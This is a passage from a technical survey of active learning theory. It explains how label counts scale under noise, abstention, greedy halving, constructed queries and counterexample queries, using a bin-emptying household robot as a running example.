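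The 280 labels are much better for comparing two thresholds that differ only on the near bins. Both thresholds make the same mistakes on the distant bins, so these cancel, and each bin where the thresholds differ has a weight of 1. The robot therefore gets the same difference in error from 280 labels as from all 1,000. This means the learner can use a small p only where the plausible rules agree.

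Beygelzimer and her co-authors show that if p never falls below some minimum p_min, the learner needs to see at most 2/p_min² times as many situations as a passive learner. For a minimum of 0.1 this factor is 200, which is too large to be of much use. Their main method instead keeps a candidate set and sets p to the largest difference in loss (a score for how bad a prediction is) between any two candidates on the situation. After weighting by 1/p, the difference between any two candidates' losses is at most 1, so no single label can change the comparison very much.

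When every prediction is either right or wrong, the largest difference is 0 or 1, and the method queries everything in the disagreement region, much like A². If rules give graded predictions, such as a 60% or 70% chance that the owner wants a bin emptied, the method is unlikely to query cases where the candidates differ only slightly.

After T situations, the expected number of label requests is at most of order θ(βT + √T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where θ is a version adapted to the loss. In the method of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, the term corresponding to √T grows only with log²T. For a million situations, √T is 1,000 and (ln T)² is about 190. When β is close to zero, importance weighting therefore reduces the label count to roughly the square root of the passive count, a large but not exponential reduction.

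In an experiment with 2,000 training images of handwritten 3s and 5s, the learner requested fewer than a third of the labels and did about as well on new images as one that had all of them. A simpler version, which set p by how much ten decision trees disagreed, with a minimum of 0.1, needed 65.6% of the labels to match passive learning.

### Doing without a candidate set

A method that permanently removes rules can lose the best one through a single error, for example if the training program fails to find a good fit. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) uses importance weights to avoid this. For each new situation, the learner finds the rule with the lowest weighted error so far, and the best rule that gives the situation the opposite label. If the gap G between their errors is small, the learner always asks for the label. Otherwise, it asks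 with a probability that is roughly proportional to 1/G² + 1/G and shrinks as the record grows.

That probability never reaches zero, and the learner searches the whole class each time, so it can still choose a rule that looked bad early on. After n situations, the error guarantee is about the same as for a passive learner with n labels. The expected number of requests is at most 2θβn plus a term of order θ√n, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

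Weighted labels are also easier to reuse. Suppose the robot's designers notice the problem with food scraps and give it a new class with separate thresholds for food and other bins. The labels inferred by the earlier method are now unsafe to use because they include food bins at 35% marked "leave it". An importance-weighted record holds only the owner's own answers and the probability of asking for each. As *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains, the selection bias is known exactly, so the learner can correct for it, but the weights add variance. If the robot rarely asked about food bins at 35%, a few heavily weighted answers may determine the new food threshold.

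A common remedy is to cap the weights. If the robot caps them at 5 in the example with 1,000 bins, the variation caused by which distant bins it asks about falls by half, from about 2.7 percentage points to 1.3. But the average estimate drops from 12% to 8%, because each distant mistake now counts only half as much as it should. *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) notes that it had been unclear how to choose a cap that still gives the learner a good guarantee. The paper derives a cap from a penalty on rules whose weighted errors have a large average square, because their estimates are the least reliable.

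## How far noise limits the savings

Both active label counts in the previous section contain the term β²/ε². Halving ε quadruples this term, just as it quadruples the leading term for passive learning. In 2006, Matti Kääriäinen showed, with a proof that needs only two rules, that no active learner can avoid this growth without further assumptions about the labels.

### Two rules and a biased coin

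Suppose 21% of the objects the robot finds on the floor are magazines. The owner wants some of them put away and others left, for reasons the robot can't observe. The robot is choosing between two rules. One always puts magazines away and the other always leaves them, and both are right about everything else. One rule is right for 52.4% of magazines and the other for 47.6%, but the robot doesn't know which is which.

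The better rule is wrong on 0.21 × 0.476 = 0.10 of all objects, so β = 0.1. The other is wrong on 0.21 × 0.524 = 0.11. If ε is just below 0.01, the robot has to find out which answer is more common.

The robot learns nothing by asking about other objects, because both rules get those right. Each answer about a magazine is like one toss of a slightly biased coin, and the robot can't pick a more informative magazine because nothing it can see predicts the answer. The best it can do is ask about many magazines and go with the majority answer. To be right 95% of the time, it needs about 1,200 answers.

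For other values of β and ε, let the two rules differ on a region of probability p, where one label has probability ½ + γ and the other ½ − γ. The better rule's error is p(½ − γ), which we set equal to β, and the worse rule's error is higher by 2γp, which we set equal to ε. This gives p = 2β + ε and γ = ε/(2p), which is about ε/(4β) when ε is small. Finding the better rule is then like telling whether a coin lands heads with probability ½ + γ or ½ − γ, which takes on the order of 1/γ² tosses, so the number of labels needed is on the order of β²/ε². *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) also traces the limit on active learning to this coin-tossing problem.

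A later version of the argument adds the VC dimension d by dividing the region into d equal parts, each with its own coin, and letting the class label the parts in every possible way. An answer about one part gives no information about the others, and the learner has to get most of them right, so it needs on the order of dβ²/ε² labels.

The two-rule argument applies to almost every class, because it needs only one situation where two rules differ and another where they agree. Thresholds have both, so it applies to them even though their star number is only 2.

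The robot still needs fewer labels than a passive learner, which would have to label about 5,700 randomly chosen items to collect 1,200 answers about magazines. But the saving stays at a factor of about five however small ε is.

### Where exponential savings end

For a class with a small disagreement coefficient, active learning needs roughly d(β²/ε² + log(1/ε)) labels. The table shows the two terms for d = 1 and β = 0.01, ignoring constants.

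| ε | β²/ε² | ln(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 9.2 |

The learner seems to achieve exponential savings until ε is about as small as β. Below that, each tenfold improvement in accuracy takes a hundred times as many labels.

The lower bound is a serious obstacle only for a user who needs an error much less than 10% above β, the best rule's error. A user who would accept an error 10% above β, such as 0.011 instead of 0.01, can set ε = β/10. The term β²/ε² is then 100, whatever β is.

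### Bounded noise

The magazine problem is hard because the owner's answers are so evenly split. Let η(x) be the probability that situation x gets the label 1. Under Massart noise, also called bounded noise, η(x) is at least a fixed distance γ from ½ in every situation. The class must also contain the best possible rule, the one that gives each situation its more likely label. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, call this the simplest noise model beyond the realizable case.

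Suppose the owner uses a single threshold for all bins but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. Then γ = 0.4 and β = 0.1. The robot can still run binary search on 1,000 bins if it asks each question seven times and goes with the majority. A majority of seven is wrong about 0.3% of the time, so all ten steps succeed with about 97% probability. The search takes 70 labels and finds the threshold to within about a thousandth of the bins. By comparison, β²/ε² is 10,000 when ε = 0.001.

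Repeating a question helps only if the owner's errors are independent from one answer to the next. If the owner would give the same wrong answer again, the robot can instead ask about seven bins with nearly the same level, which requires a larger pool.

This problem has the same β as the magazine problem, but here a rule that often differs from the best one must have a higher error. Wherever the two differ, the rule is wrong with probability at least ½ + γ and the best rule with probability at most ½ − γ. A rule that differs from the best one on a region of probability p therefore has an error at least 2γp higher. So any rule whose error is within ε of the best differs from the best rule on at most ε/(2γ) of situations, a share that shrinks with ε. In the magazine problem, the two rules differ on about a fifth of the objects however small ε gets.

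The number of labels still depends heavily on γ. If the owner is wrong 45% of the time, the robot has to ask each question about 660 times, and the search takes 6,600 labels. Halving ε adds only about one step to the search, but that step takes about 660 more labels. Under bounded noise, as in the realizable case, worst-case exponential savings require a finite star number.

### Tsybakov noise

People are rarely equally reliable about easy and difficult cases. Near the threshold, the owner may be close to indifferent, and then no fixed γ works. Tsybakov noise allows such cases as long as they are uncommon. For an exponent α between 0 and 1, the condition is

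P(|η(x) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0,

where C is a constant. The class must again contain the best possible rule. When α is close to 1, cases close to a coin flip are very rare, much as under bounded noise. When α is close to 0, the condition allows almost any amount of noise.

Suppose the owner says "empty it" half the time for a bin that is 60% full, and this chance rises by one percentage point for each point of fill above 60% and falls by one for each point below. If fill levels are spread evenly, the probability that η is within t of ½ is 2t. The exponent on t is 1, so α = ½.

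This example is simple enough to work out the label counts directly:

1. A threshold that is off by m has an excess error of m². At 70%, for example, m = 0.1 and the excess is 0.01. To reach an excess of ε, the robot has to find the threshold to within √ε.
2. At that distance, the owner's answers favour one label by only about √ε. Detecting this takes on the order of 1/ε labels from bins near the threshold.
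3. An active learner can ask about those bins only. For a passive learner, only a fraction of about √ε of random bins land that close, so it needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5 labels.

For ε = 0.0001, the active learner needs roughly 10,000 labels, while a passive learner needs roughly a million. This is a large saving, but the active learner's label count still grows as a power of 1/ε rather than as log(1/ε).

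In general, passive learning needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α) labels. Hanneke and colleagues removed the last logarithmic factor from this bound, resolving a 20-year-old open question. For thresholds, active learning needs about 1/ε^(2−2α) labels. Zhu and Nowak cite earlier work by Castro and Nowak for a lower bound that is also polynomial in 1/ε, so a better algorithm can't restore exponential savings under this condition.

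| α | Share of situations within t of a coin flip | Passive labels | Active labels for thresholds | Saving at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | t⁹ | 1/ε^1.1 | 1/ε^0.2 | 500-fold |
| 0.5 | t | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε | 32-fold |
| 0.1 | t^(1/9) | 1/ε^1.9 | 1/ε^1.8 | 2-fold |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For other classes, Hanneke and Yang found that the worst-case number of labels under Tsybakov noise always grows more slowly for active learning than for passive learning. If α is at most ½, the star number hardly matters, because resolving the close calls takes more labels than searching for exceptions.

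The robot usually won't know α, but it can count the labels it needs in each round to halve the disagreement region. Under bounded noise, this number stays about the same. In the example with α = ½, it quadruples each round, because halving the distance to the threshold also halves the bias in the owner's answers.

### Consistent answers with no correct rule

Both noise conditions assume that the class contains the best possible rule. Without that assumption, the β²/ε² term can return even if the owner never gives a wrong answer.

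Suppose the owner has a firm view about each magazine, depending on its articles, so asking about the same magazine twice gives the same answer. But the robot's rules treat all magazines alike, and the answer about one doesn't reveal the answer about the next. As long as there are plenty of magazines to ask about, the robot still needs about 1,200 answers.

Ben-David and colleagues build their lower bound for passive learning in a similar way. They spread a small probability evenly over many situations and fix each situation's label in advance by flipping a slightly biased coin. A learner can memorize every label it sees, but it still has to predict the labels it hasn't seen. Their learning algorithm combines memorized labels with the rule that fits best, so it can give the right answer about a situation it has seen even if no rule in the class does.

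The number of distinct situations limits this difficulty. If the house has only 300 magazines, the robot can ask about each one once and know every answer.

The way the robot describes a situation can also determine whether the best possible rule is among those it considers. In the food-scraps example, no single threshold is right if the description includes a bin's contents. Suppose the robot records only the level. A bin between 30% and 60% full then gets the label "empty it" with probability 0.2, because that share of bins holds food. Every other bin has a definite label. This is bounded noise with γ = 0.3, and the 60% threshold is the best possible rule. As with the kitchen questions, this works only if the robot chooses at random among bins with the same level.

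### A leading term without the disagreement coefficient

Kääriäinen's lower bound was below the number of labels that known methods needed. For example, the leading term in the label count for Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni's method is larger than the lower bound by a factor of the disagreement coefficient θ.

Hanneke closed this gap in 2025 with an algorithm whose leading term is smaller than the passive one, βd/ε², by a factor proportional to β, for every class. This makes it of order

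dβ²/ε²,

which matches the lower bound. The comparison is with an optimal passive learner, like the one that Mathiasen and colleagues constructed.

The saving depends on β. The table uses d = 10 and ε = 0.0001 and leaves out constants.

| β | Passive leading term | Active leading term | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 million | 10 million | 10-fold |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000-fold |

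For linear separators on a sphere in 100 dimensions, with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the older leading term was about nine tenths of the passive leading term, and the new one is about a tenth of it.

#### Splitting the situations into regions

Hanneke and colleagues describe the 2025 algorithm as gradually removing bad rules from the class while adaptively isolating regions of high variance, where comparisons between good rules are noisiest. They adapt this strategy to passive learning under Tsybakov noise. Their version looks for two rules that have nearly the same error but differ on many situations, and moves those situations into a separate region. It repeats this until no such pair is left, then learns each region separately.

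A small example shows how splitting can help. Suppose the class has nine rules and the owner's answers are consistent. Rule A is wrong only about drawings, which are 10% of objects. The other eight rules are right about drawings, but each is wrong about a different kind of object that makes up 10.1% of the total. Rule A therefore has the lowest error rate, but only by 0.001.

The nine rules disagree about 91% of objects. If the robot asks about objects chosen at random from that 91%, it needs about 490,000 labels to establish with 95% confidence that A is better than even one of the others.

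Suppose the robot now separates out the objects on which A and one other rule, B, disagree. If B is wrong about books, this region contains the drawings and the books. Outside it, A is always right, and each of the seven remaining rules is wrong about one object in eight. Inside it, A and B are each wrong about half the time, while the other seven rules are always right. About 50 labels outside the region and ten inside are enough to find a rule that is always right in each part. The robot then uses A outside the region and one of the seven inside, and makes no mistakes.

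This case is unusually easy because every object has a definite answer. If some answers are close to coin flips, splitting can't make them clearer. But such cases can't be very common when β is small, because any rule gets nearly half of them wrong. If they made up much more than 2β of all situations, even the best rule would have an error above β. Measuring a difference of ε within a region of probability 2β takes on the order of β²/ε² labels, and no learner can avoid this part of the total.

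#### Always better, but rarely exponentially better

The leading terms of the active and passive label counts both grow with 1/ε². Once these terms dominate, halving ε quadruples both counts, so the passive learner still needs about 1/β times as many labels as the active one. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, the active learner saves about nine labels out of ten. At a 40% error rate, the theoretical factor is only 2.5, and the constants left out of the formulas could easily outweigh it.

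When β is very small, the leading term may no longer be the largest part of the label count. An agnostic learner must also handle noise-free problems, so the lower bound based on the star number still applies. If the star number is infinite, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case. With ε = 0.0001, 1/ε is 10,000, ten times the active leading term for β = 0.001. The saving would then be closer to 100-fold than 1,000-fold.

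At β = 0 the leading term disappears, and the worst-case savings are exponential only if the star number is finite.

### Declining to answer

The robot needed 1,200 answers about magazines to choose between two rules that are almost equally bad. It could instead let the owner decide what to do with magazines. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy showed in 2021 that this option can restore exponential savings.

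In their setting, a learner may decline to predict a label, at a price slightly below ½. A random guess is wrong half the time, so declining is slightly cheaper than guessing. The learner's total cost is

P(it answers and is wrong) + (½ − γ) · P(it declines),

and this must be at most β + ε, where β is still the error of the best rule in the class, which always answers. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy make no assumptions about the noise. They prove that a learner with this option achieves exponential savings whenever these are possible in the realizable case.

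Suppose the penalty for declining is 0.45. If the robot declines for every magazine, it never has to find out which answer is more common, and its total penalty is 0.21 × 0.45 ≈ 0.095, less than the better rule's error of 0.10.

It does have to check that magazines really are close calls. Zhu and Nowak do this by keeping a range of plausible values for η(x), the probability that the label is 1, in each situation:

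- If the whole range is above or below ½, the learner predicts the more likely label.
- If the range includes ½ but lies entirely between 0.45 and 0.55, the learner declines.
- Otherwise, it requests the label.

The learner no longer has to ask once the range is narrower than 0.05, because a range that narrow either excludes ½ or fits between 0.45 and 0.55. Narrowing the range that far for magazines takes about 1,500 answers at 95% confidence.

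The 1,500 answers needed when declining is allowed are more than the 1,200 needed to choose a rule when ε = 0.01, so declining saves nothing at that accuracy. But the 1,500 doesn't depend on ε, while choosing a rule in the corresponding problem takes about 109,000 answers with ε = 0.001 and about 11 million with ε = 0.0001. The number of answers also grows with 1/γ² as the penalty for declining approaches ½.

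Zhu and Nowak's method also avoids what they call noise-seeking, a common weakness of active learners. A learner that requests labels wherever it is uncertain keeps returning to cases that are nearly coin flips, because no number of labels makes them predictable. Their method stops requesting labels for a situation once it has established that the answer is nearly a coin flip.

They prove that their learner declines only when even the best possible prediction would be wrong at least 45% of the time. If someone later insists on an answer every time, the robot can toss a coin for each magazine where it would have declined. A coin toss is wrong half the time, so guessing adds at most 0.05 × 0.21, or about 0.01, to the error.

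The savings come from changing the task, so they don't contradict Kääriäinen's bound. The owner answers fewer questions during training but has to deal with a fifth of the objects afterwards. This works well if the owner doesn't much mind what happens to magazines, but less well if each magazine matters to the owner and looks like a close call only because of the robot's rules.

### Learning probabilities instead of labels

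Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy left open how to run such a learner efficiently, and Zhu and Nowak solved this with regression. Their learner uses functions that give the probability of each label, such as a 70% chance that the owner wants a bin emptied. It fits a function by minimizing the squared difference between the function's probabilities and the labels. Standard software can do this for many classes of functions, whereas finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is much harder.

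In return, Zhu and Nowak's main guarantee assumes that the class contains the true probability function, which is a stronger requirement than containing the best rule. Suppose the owner's threshold is 60% and the owner says "empty it" 90% of the time just above it. A class of gradual curves might include one that crosses 50% probability at the threshold, and so makes the right predictions, even though every curve in the class gives the wrong probabilities near the threshold. They also extend their method to some cases where the class doesn't contain the true function.

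*Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) relaxes the assumption further. The class must be convex, meaning that any average of two functions in it is also in it, and it must satisfy a condition considerably weaker than containing the true function. The label counts are then comparable to those of earlier regression methods, which can fail under this weaker condition. In each round, the new algorithm fits a function from the full class to the labels it has just requested. At the end, it combines these functions into one classifier, which may lie outside the class. The class of simple threshold rules isn't convex, because the average of two rules takes a middle value between their thresholds, so a user would have to enlarge the class first.

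If the true function belongs to the class, active learning can need exponentially fewer labels than passive learning despite noisy answers, even when the goal is to learn the probabilities themselves. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) studies logistic functions, S-shaped curves that turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. The learner knows how common each situation is and may ask about the same one repeatedly. In one example with N possible situations, an active learner needs on the order of log N · log log N labels, exponentially fewer than a passive learner. For a million situations, that is about 40 labels if constants are ignored.

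The number of labels the algorithm needs is at most a power of the number needed by the best possible active learner for the same problem, up to factors logarithmic in the accuracy and the number of situations. So if some active learner needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels, this algorithm does too, and the user doesn't have to know in advance whether the problem is easy.

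## Choosing a more selective rule or a richer kind of question

A disagreement-based learner can waste many labels because it treats every situation in the disagreement region alike, whether half of the surviving rules label it differently from the rest or only one does.

Suppose the robot finds 1,024 kinds of object on the floor, and the owner wants it to leave exactly one kind alone. There are also ten crates, each containing half of the kinds, and no two kinds are in exactly the same set of crates. The owner wants the robot to leave a crate alone if the protected kind is inside, and to put the crate away otherwise. All 1,034 items turn up equally often.

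An answer about a crate rules out half of the kinds, so ten questions about crates always identify the protected one. An answer about a single object usually rules out only that kind. CAL treats crates and single objects alike because the surviving rules disagree about every item. It asks about whatever turns up. At first, only 1% of its questions are about crates, and it needs about 160 labels on average.

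*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives a general version of this example. With N kinds, the balanced questions need log₂ N labels, while disagreement-based methods need on the order of N/log N. For a million kinds, that is 20 labels compared with roughly 50,000. CAL is still close to the best possible learner for the worst pool, which would contain no crates. But this pool contains crates, and the robot can tell which questions are balanced before it asks any.

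### Greedy halving

Greedy halving picks the question that splits the surviving rules most evenly. For thresholds this is binary search, and in the example above it means asking about the ten crates.

Dasgupta proved in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* that greedy halving is nearly as good as any other strategy. If some strategy always identifies the correct rule among N within m questions, greedy halving needs at most about m·ln N questions.

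To see why, suppose that at most a fraction r of the surviving rules give the minority answer to any question. If the best strategy gets the majority answer every time, its m questions remove at most a fraction mr of these rules. They have to remove all but one, so r must be at least about 1/m. Each greedy question therefore removes at least about 1/m of the survivors, and m·ln N questions leave only one. For the crates, this bound is 69 questions, although greedy halving needs only ten.

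The learner has to count the surviving rules on each side of every possible question, or estimate the counts from a random sample of those rules. It also needs reliable answers because, as with CAL, one wrong answer permanently removes the correct rule. Price and Zhou add that greedy halving chooses its questions predictably, so a few wrong labels on those questions can mislead it completely.

### The splitting index

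Counting the surviving rules doesn't work for infinite classes. It also gives weight to distinctions that don't matter, since the learner doesn't need to separate two rules that differ on less than ε of situations. In his 2005 paper on coarse bounds, Dasgupta counts pairs of rules instead.

The splitting index is defined using finite sets of pairs of rules, where the two rules in each pair differ on more than a fraction ε of situations. An answer settles a pair if it removes at least one of the two rules. A question ρ-splits a set if each possible answer would settle at least a fraction ρ of its pairs. The splitting index is the largest ρ such that, for every such set, a question about a random situation ρ-splits the set with probability at least τ.

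In the example, an answer about a crate eliminates half of the rules, which leaves a quarter of all pairs of rules and settles the other three quarters. Learning that the robot should put away a single object settles only 0.2%. The crates make up about 1% of the pool, so for this set of pairs ρ is 0.75 if τ is 0.01. The index depends on the worst set of pairs, so it can be lower.

A learner needs a pool of about 1/τ situations to find a good question, and at least on the order of 1/ρ labels. Dasgupta's algorithm comes within a factor of d of this minimum number of labels, ignoring logarithms. A larger pool lets the learner rely on rarer questions, which may have a higher ρ. For thresholds, ρ is ½ with τ = ε, so a pool of order 1/ε is enough.

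### Skipping part of the disagreement region

A more cautious way to save labels is to request them in only part of the disagreement region. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, do this with a predictor that can answer 0, answer 1 or abstain. The learner requests labels only where the predictor abstains.

The predictor may contradict each surviving rule on at most a fraction η of the pool. The best rule is one of the survivors, so the same limit applies to it. Within that limit, the predictor abstains as rarely as possible. It can be found by solving a linear program with three probabilities for each situation (one for each response) and one constraint for each surviving rule. If η = 0, the predictor must abstain on the whole disagreement region, and the method reduces to ordinary disagreement-based learning.

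The learner works in rounds, halving its target error each time and setting η to 1/64 of the target. Suppose the rules are linear separators on a sphere in 100 dimensions, and those with error up to 0.01 remain. As before, their boundaries fill a band with probability about 0.25. But each rule's errors lie mainly close to the true boundary and reach the outer part of the band in only a few directions. A predictor could therefore abstain only in a narrower band, with probability about 0.05, and follow the true rule elsewhere. It would contradict each remaining rule with probability less than 1/64 of 0.01. The linear program finds a predictor that abstains no more often than this, without knowing the true rule.

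The learner now draws its questions from a region a fifth as large. To reach an overall error of 0.005, it needs an error rate of about 10% inside that region instead of 2%, which takes far fewer labels.

Zhang and Chaudhuri show that their method's label count has the same form as CAL's, but with a smaller quantity in place of θ. For linear separators under log-concave distributions, the label count is of order d·log(1/ε), compared with d^(3/2)·log²(1/ε) for disagreement-based learning, up to smaller logarithmic factors. The method also works when no rule is perfect, if the learner uses confidence bounds to remove rules, as A² does.

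The main drawback is the amount of computation. The program needs a constraint for every way the surviving rules can label the pool. For 1,000 situations and d = 10, there could be up to about 10²⁴ constraints.

### Optimising how often to ask

*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (Huang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) presents Active Cover, a selective method that can run on an ordinary training program. For each situation x in the disagreement region, it chooses a probability P(x) of requesting the label and weights each answer by 1/P(x), as in importance weighting. Outside the region, it uses the current best rule's label.

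Active Cover keeps these probabilities low while limiting an average for each rule in the class. The average is the sum of 1/P(x) over the situations where that rule differs from the current best one, divided by the number of situations in the whole pool. It determines how much chance affects the comparison between the two rules. If a rule differs from the best one on only 0.1% of situations, setting P(x) to 0.01 there makes its average only 0.1. Active Cover can therefore ask rarely in situations where only one unusual rule differs from the best one. The limits are looser for rules that already look bad.

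The paper constructs a problem where, in most situations, only one rule differs from the best rule, and in the few others, the rules split evenly. Over n situations, Active Cover uses on the order of √n labels, while earlier practical methods use on the order of n. For a million situations, that is about 1,000 labels instead of a million, ignoring constants.

Active Cover's advantage was much smaller in the paper's experiments, which were the first to compare the practical agnostic methods. Huang and colleagues used 22 datasets with between a thousand and a million examples. They trained on 80% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and repeated this for nine random orders. They repeatedly doubled the number of labels, from 10 to 10,240. For speed, they ran an approximate version of Active Cover that processes one example at a time.

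The table shows how much each method reduced the test error, averaged over these label budgets, relative to a passive learner with default settings.

| Method | Settings tuned for each dataset | One setting for all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Active Cover (approximate version) | 16.1% | 7.2% |
| Asking throughout the disagreement region | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Importance weighting without a candidate set | 14.7% | 8.6% |
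| Passive learning | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Active Cover barely beat the plain disagreement rule with settings tuned for each dataset, and it did no better than passive learning with one setting for all of them (the second column). The single-setting comparison is closer to real use, because tuning needs labelled data that an active learner doesn't yet have. These results are from 2015 and cover only linear models, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on large neural networks.

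### Coming close to the best possible count

None of the noise-tolerant methods so far is guaranteed to find the crates quickly. Price and Zhou make two main changes to greedy halving so that it finds them quickly even when some answers are wrong.

- A wrong answer costs a rule about 1% of its weight instead of removing it.
- The learner draws each question at random from the situations where the weighted vote is close, so that a few wrong labels can't affect every question.

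The algorithm also has to keep the weight from settling on the wrong group of similar rules. When one group holds most of the weight, the algorithm records a rule from it as a possible answer, then counts the group at half its weight when choosing later questions. At the end, it compares the few rules it has recorded.

For a fixed confidence level, this algorithm needs at most on the order of m*·log|H| labels, where m* is the number the best possible learner needs and |H| is the number of rules in the class. The comparison slightly favors the algorithm, because m* is for a problem with somewhat different values of β and ε. But this bound is for the actual distribution of situations, whereas the star number bounds are for the worst one.

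The guarantee holds only if ε is at least a constant times β. That constant is at least 27,000 where Price and Zhou give numbers, so for ε = 0.05 the best rule could be wrong about no more than two situations in a million. The algorithm also has to know the distribution, be able to ask about any situation in it, and keep a weight for every rule. Price and Zhou leave open how well the method works with a finite pool.

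The factor log|H| arises because planning which questions to ask is hard. Choosing the fewest questions resembles set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible. The items are the wrong rules, and each question covers the ones its answer would remove. Price and Zhou prove that, even without noise, guaranteeing a number of questions within c·log|H| times the best is NP-hard for some constant c. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can avoid this factor for every class, though it can be smaller for particular classes such as thresholds.

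### Constructing the situation

If the pool contains no balanced questions, the learner may be able to construct them. Suppose that 99 kinds of object are each described by two numbers and, when plotted, lie on a circle. The owner either has no exception or protects one kind, which a straight line separates from the rest. If the robot asks only questions from the pool, it needs at least 94 labels for 95% confidence, as in the earlier example with 99 objects.

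If the robot can also ask about points far outside the circle, it needs at most about eight questions. It first asks about a point far to the east. A line that cuts off a kind on the eastern half of the circle also has this point on its far side, so the answer shows whether the exception lies in that half. If the answers for east and west are both "no", there is no exception. Otherwise, each further question about a point far out in a suitable direction halves the remaining arc.

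Wang and Dughmi prove that halfspaces in the plane are exponentially learnable in this way under every distribution. A constant number of constructed questions is enough to settle the labels of a constant share of any pool. Repeating this settles the whole pool, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size.

Constructed questions don't help with intervals. A short vacuuming period affects only the labels of times inside it, so the label of a distant point wouldn't reveal where the period is.

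Nobody has yet found a measure that characterizes how many labels a learner needs when it can construct its own questions, as the star number does for pools. The number of labels a teacher would need to show, if the teacher could also construct situations, is not enough. Wang and Dughmi describe a class in which two such labels always suffice, but a learner that doesn't know the target still needs a number that grows as a power of 1/ε. They conjecture that exponential savings are possible only if the learner can halve the possible labellings of a pool with a constant number of questions.

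In practice, a constructed situation may make no sense to the person. If the two numbers were weight and size, a point far outside the circle might have a negative weight. For questions about rewards, the constructed situation would be an invented scenario.

### Using a large pool instead

A big enough pool may contain something close to the situation the learner would have constructed. Sharma shows when this works for halfspaces through the origin, where the label depends only on a situation's direction from the origin. There are two conditions:

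- No flat surface through the origin has positive probability.
- For every range of directions, however narrow, either that range or the opposite one has positive probability.

To ask about a direction, the learner waits for a pool situation that points almost the same way or almost the opposite way, and reverses the answer if it is opposite. A nearby situation can have a different label only if the true boundary passes between it and the direction in question. Sharma therefore modifies an existing algorithm for constructed questions so that it tolerates wrong answers close to the boundary. In n dimensions, the label count is of order n·log³n·log(n/(εδ)) for every distribution that meets the conditions.

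Without the second condition, the pool may never contain the useful directions. In one of Sharma's examples with ε = 0.00025, a pool learner needs at least 500 labels in the worst case, even with unlimited unlabelled data, while 11 constructed questions are enough. The first condition rules out situations that lie exactly on the true boundary. Even a tiny tilt of the boundary changes their labels, and no other situation is close enough to settle them.

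The drawback is the number of unlabelled situations the learner must draw. Even when every direction is equally likely, the number of draws per question grows like n/(εδ) raised to a power proportional to n. Taking that power as n − 1 and ignoring constants, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each question takes about 36 million draws in three dimensions and more than 10³⁸ in ten. Other methods need far fewer for that distribution, with a pool of only about n/ε situations. But Sharma also cites a lower bound for halfspaces that needn't pass through the origin, under Gaussian distributions. Under that bound, any learner whose label count stays near d·log(1/ε) has to inspect a number of situations that grows exponentially with 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

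### Asking about many situations at once

For intervals it helps more to ask about a whole set of times. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) studies region queries, which ask whether every situation in some region has a given label. If the robot has a pool of 3,000 sampled times of day, it can ask whether the owner forbids vacuuming at every sampled time before noon, then move the cut-off earlier or later depending on the answer. With twelve such questions, the robot can find the first allowed time or learn that there is none. It then needs at most twelve ordinary questions, each about a single time, to find the last allowed time. If the owner never allows vacuuming, a robot limited to ordinary questions would have to ask about all 3,000 times to establish that.

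For any class with VC dimension d, Kontonis and colleagues construct a fixed family of fairly simple regions. By asking about these regions, a learner can label n situations exactly with on the order of d·log n questions. These questions are harder to answer because the person has to consider a whole region and may overlook an exception. Comparison questions, which ask which of two situations is closer to the boundary, are easier, but they improve on passive learning only for halfspaces in up to two dimensions.

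### Asking for a counterexample

The person can also choose the example. In the search query that Beygelzimer and colleagues analyse, the learner asks the person for a situation that every surviving rule labels wrongly, or for confirmation that there is none. A counterexample to only one rule might lie at the edge of that rule's interval and give very little information about the others.

Their algorithm uses a sequence of larger and larger hypothesis classes. For vacuuming, the first class contains only "never", the next allows one period a day, the next up to two, and so on. The procedure, in the noise-free case, is:

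1. Ask for a counterexample to all the surviving rules in the current class.
2. If the person gives one, record it and move to the smallest class with a rule that fits every label so far. If there is none, stop if the target error is already at most ε, and otherwise halve it.
3. Run CAL on the surviving rules until their error inside the disagreement region is at most the target, then go back to step 1.

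The first search produces an allowed time, so the robot avoids the long hunt that makes intervals hard. By the time the robot considers k periods, it has an example from each one and a forbidden time between each neighbouring pair, so θ is at most 4k. If the correct rule has three periods and ε = 0.001, the algorithm makes at most 13 searches. The number of ordinary labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

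A search can also reveal mistakes that CAL can't detect. In the earlier food-scraps example, a robot with a single threshold emptied half-full bins of paper and would never have asked about them. If the robot asks for a counterexample, the owner can point to one of those bins. No single threshold fits both this bin and the food bin at 35%, so the robot moves to a class with separate thresholds.

The guarantee depends on the person finding a counterexample whenever one exists. An owner who gives up too soon and says there are none could end the run while the robot is still wrong. The analysis also assumes that each counterexample's label matches the best rule's. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider this reasonable because a person who can choose the example will tend to pick a clear case.

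### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL and its noisy versions | A training program that finds the best-fitting rule | Close to the best count for the worst pool when labels are noise-free | Large classes, or when no question is much more informative than the rest |
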